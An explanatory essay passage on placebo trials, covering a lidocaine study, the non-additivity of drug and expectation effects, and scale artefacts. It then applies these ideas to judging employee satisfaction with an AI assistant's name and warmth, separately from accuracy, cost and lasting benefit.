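In *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014) tested the assumption on healthy volunteers. They injected salt water, which causes a few minutes of pain, into each person's jaw muscle four times. Two of the injections also contained lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. The researchers described one injection with lidocaine and one without as containing a strong painkiller, and the other two as plain salt water.

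The table gives the reduction in total pain, which combines how much each injection hurt and how long the pain lasted. The reduction is measured against plain salt water, truthfully described as such.

| Average reduction in total pain | Told "salt water" | Told "painkiller" |
|---|---|---|
| No lidocaine | 0 | 1,626 |
| Lidocaine | 4,653 | 5,455 |

If the effects added, openly given lidocaine would have reduced pain by 4,653 plus 1,626, or 6,279, but it reduced pain by 5,455. Believing they had received the painkiller reduced participants' pain by 1,626 without the drug but only about 800 with it. Subtracting the placebo result from the result for openly given lidocaine gives 3,829, which is 18 per cent less than the 4,653 for lidocaine given secretly.

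The evidence for this shortfall is borderline (p = 0.049), and the shortfall in peak pain was not quite significant (p = 0.065). Lund and colleagues also report that the shortfall was greatest in people with large placebo effects. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both figures are calculated from the same pain scores. If someone happened to rate the plain injection as unusually painful, both their placebo effect and their shortfall would look larger.

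Other evidence suggests that the effects often don't add. Wechsler and colleagues cite a trial of 610 people with asthma in which an optimistic description of the treatment improved the symptoms reported by patients on a placebo, but not by those on the asthma drug montelukast. *How do they add up?*, a systematic review, examined 30 studies that varied both the treatment and its description. Four found that the effects added and 16 found an interaction, though the risk of bias was high overall.

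Sometimes the choice of scale creates the interaction between a drug and the ritual of treatment. Suppose a patient starts with pain of 60 out of 100, a drug halves her pain, and a reassuring ritual removes a quarter of it. The drug alone removes 30 points and the ritual alone removes 15, but together they remove 37.5 points rather than the sum of 45. In percentages, neither changes the other's effect. A trial that compared the ritual with and without the drug would measure the drug's effect as 22.5 points.

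The 22.5 points are the right figure for a patient who will get the ritual anyway and wants to know what the drug adds. But they don't measure what the drug does by itself, and the total can't be split into 15 points caused by the ritual and only 22.5 caused by the drug. Similarly, if a sham removes nearly all of someone's pain, a real treatment has almost nothing left to relieve. It may do no better than the sham in that trial and still help people whom the ritual doesn't comfort.

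Trial results may also not carry over exactly to ordinary care. Trial patients usually know they might get a sham, whereas a doctor's patients know they are getting the real treatment. If expectations alter a drug's effect, the drug may add more or less benefit in the clinic than it did in the trial. *How do they add up?* therefore recommends trials under ordinary conditions for complaints that respond to placebos, although such trials can't show which part of the treatment works.

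### Satisfaction with an assistant's name or manner

In the earlier invented example, employees rated assistant A 1.0 point higher than assistant B on a seven-point scale, and 0.8 of that lead came from A's name. Some of the 0.8 may be response bias, but suppose the employees really feel better when they use A. Whether the company should count that as a benefit depends first on what the employees wanted from the assistant.

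Someone who writes to an assistant after a family argument may want comfort. If she feels comforted, she has got what she wanted, like a patient whose pain has eased. But someone who asks whether her lease allows a dog wants a correct answer. A familiar name and a warm tone may leave her as satisfied as the asthma patients were with the placebo inhaler, but they don't make the answer correct. Her satisfaction could harm her if it stops her from checking.

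Satisfaction might indirectly help someone who wants a finished task, since people may get through more dull work with a tool they like. If it does, the number of finished tasks should rise, and the company can count them.

The company should also ask whether the feeling lasts. In the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, the warm chatbot slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation but not their emotional health a month later. A brief lift in mood still has some value, especially if it recurs every day, but the company shouldn't describe it as an improvement in employees' mental health.

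Some satisfaction depends on a false belief. An employee may like A because she is used to it, which needn't involve any mistake, or because she thinks it makes fewer errors than B, which a blinded comparison may disprove. Open-label placebo trials suggest a way to find out how much the false belief matters. The company could tell a randomly chosen half of its employees what the blinded comparison found, then ask everyone to rate A a month later. If the informed half are as satisfied as the rest, their satisfaction probably doesn't depend on the false belief.

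"Just as satisfied" is a claim of equivalence, so this test needs a margin, the largest difference in ratings that would still count as equivalent. With a margin of half a point and a standard deviation of 1.5, the company would need about 190 people in each half. The announcement should state the result without promoting either assistant, since some critics of open-label placebo trials object that the explanation itself is so persuasive. Some people may also lower their ratings only because they think they should, so the company should check whether they keep choosing A.

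Cost matters too. If A costs $30 a month per person and B costs $10, a company with 200 employees pays an extra $48,000 a year for A, mostly for the feeling that its name produces. It could ask employees whether they would rather keep A or switch to B and each receive the $240 a year saved. Some harms are harder to measure in money, since a person who gets comfort from a chatbot may put off calling a friend or seeing a doctor.

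The case for counting such satisfaction is that people are usually the best judges of whether they feel comforted, and a more pleasant working day is worth something whatever causes it. Few people would deny that a kind nurse benefits her patients, even though her kindness doesn't heal their wounds. Doubts about response bias are a reason to measure satisfaction more carefully, but they don't make real satisfaction worthless.

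The case against counting this relief as a real benefit is that users often can't tell a pleasant feeling from good help, and companies can produce the feeling without improving the help. If buyers reward satisfaction alone, companies will have a reason to spend money on advertising and flattery instead of accuracy.

These objections are decisive when the user needs a correct answer, but much weaker when she wants company or reassurance and knows what she is using. A buyer should therefore report satisfaction separately from accuracy and finished work, because in a combined score high satisfaction could hide mistakes. Satisfaction with a wrong answer should count against an assistant, since a satisfied user is less likely to look for the error.
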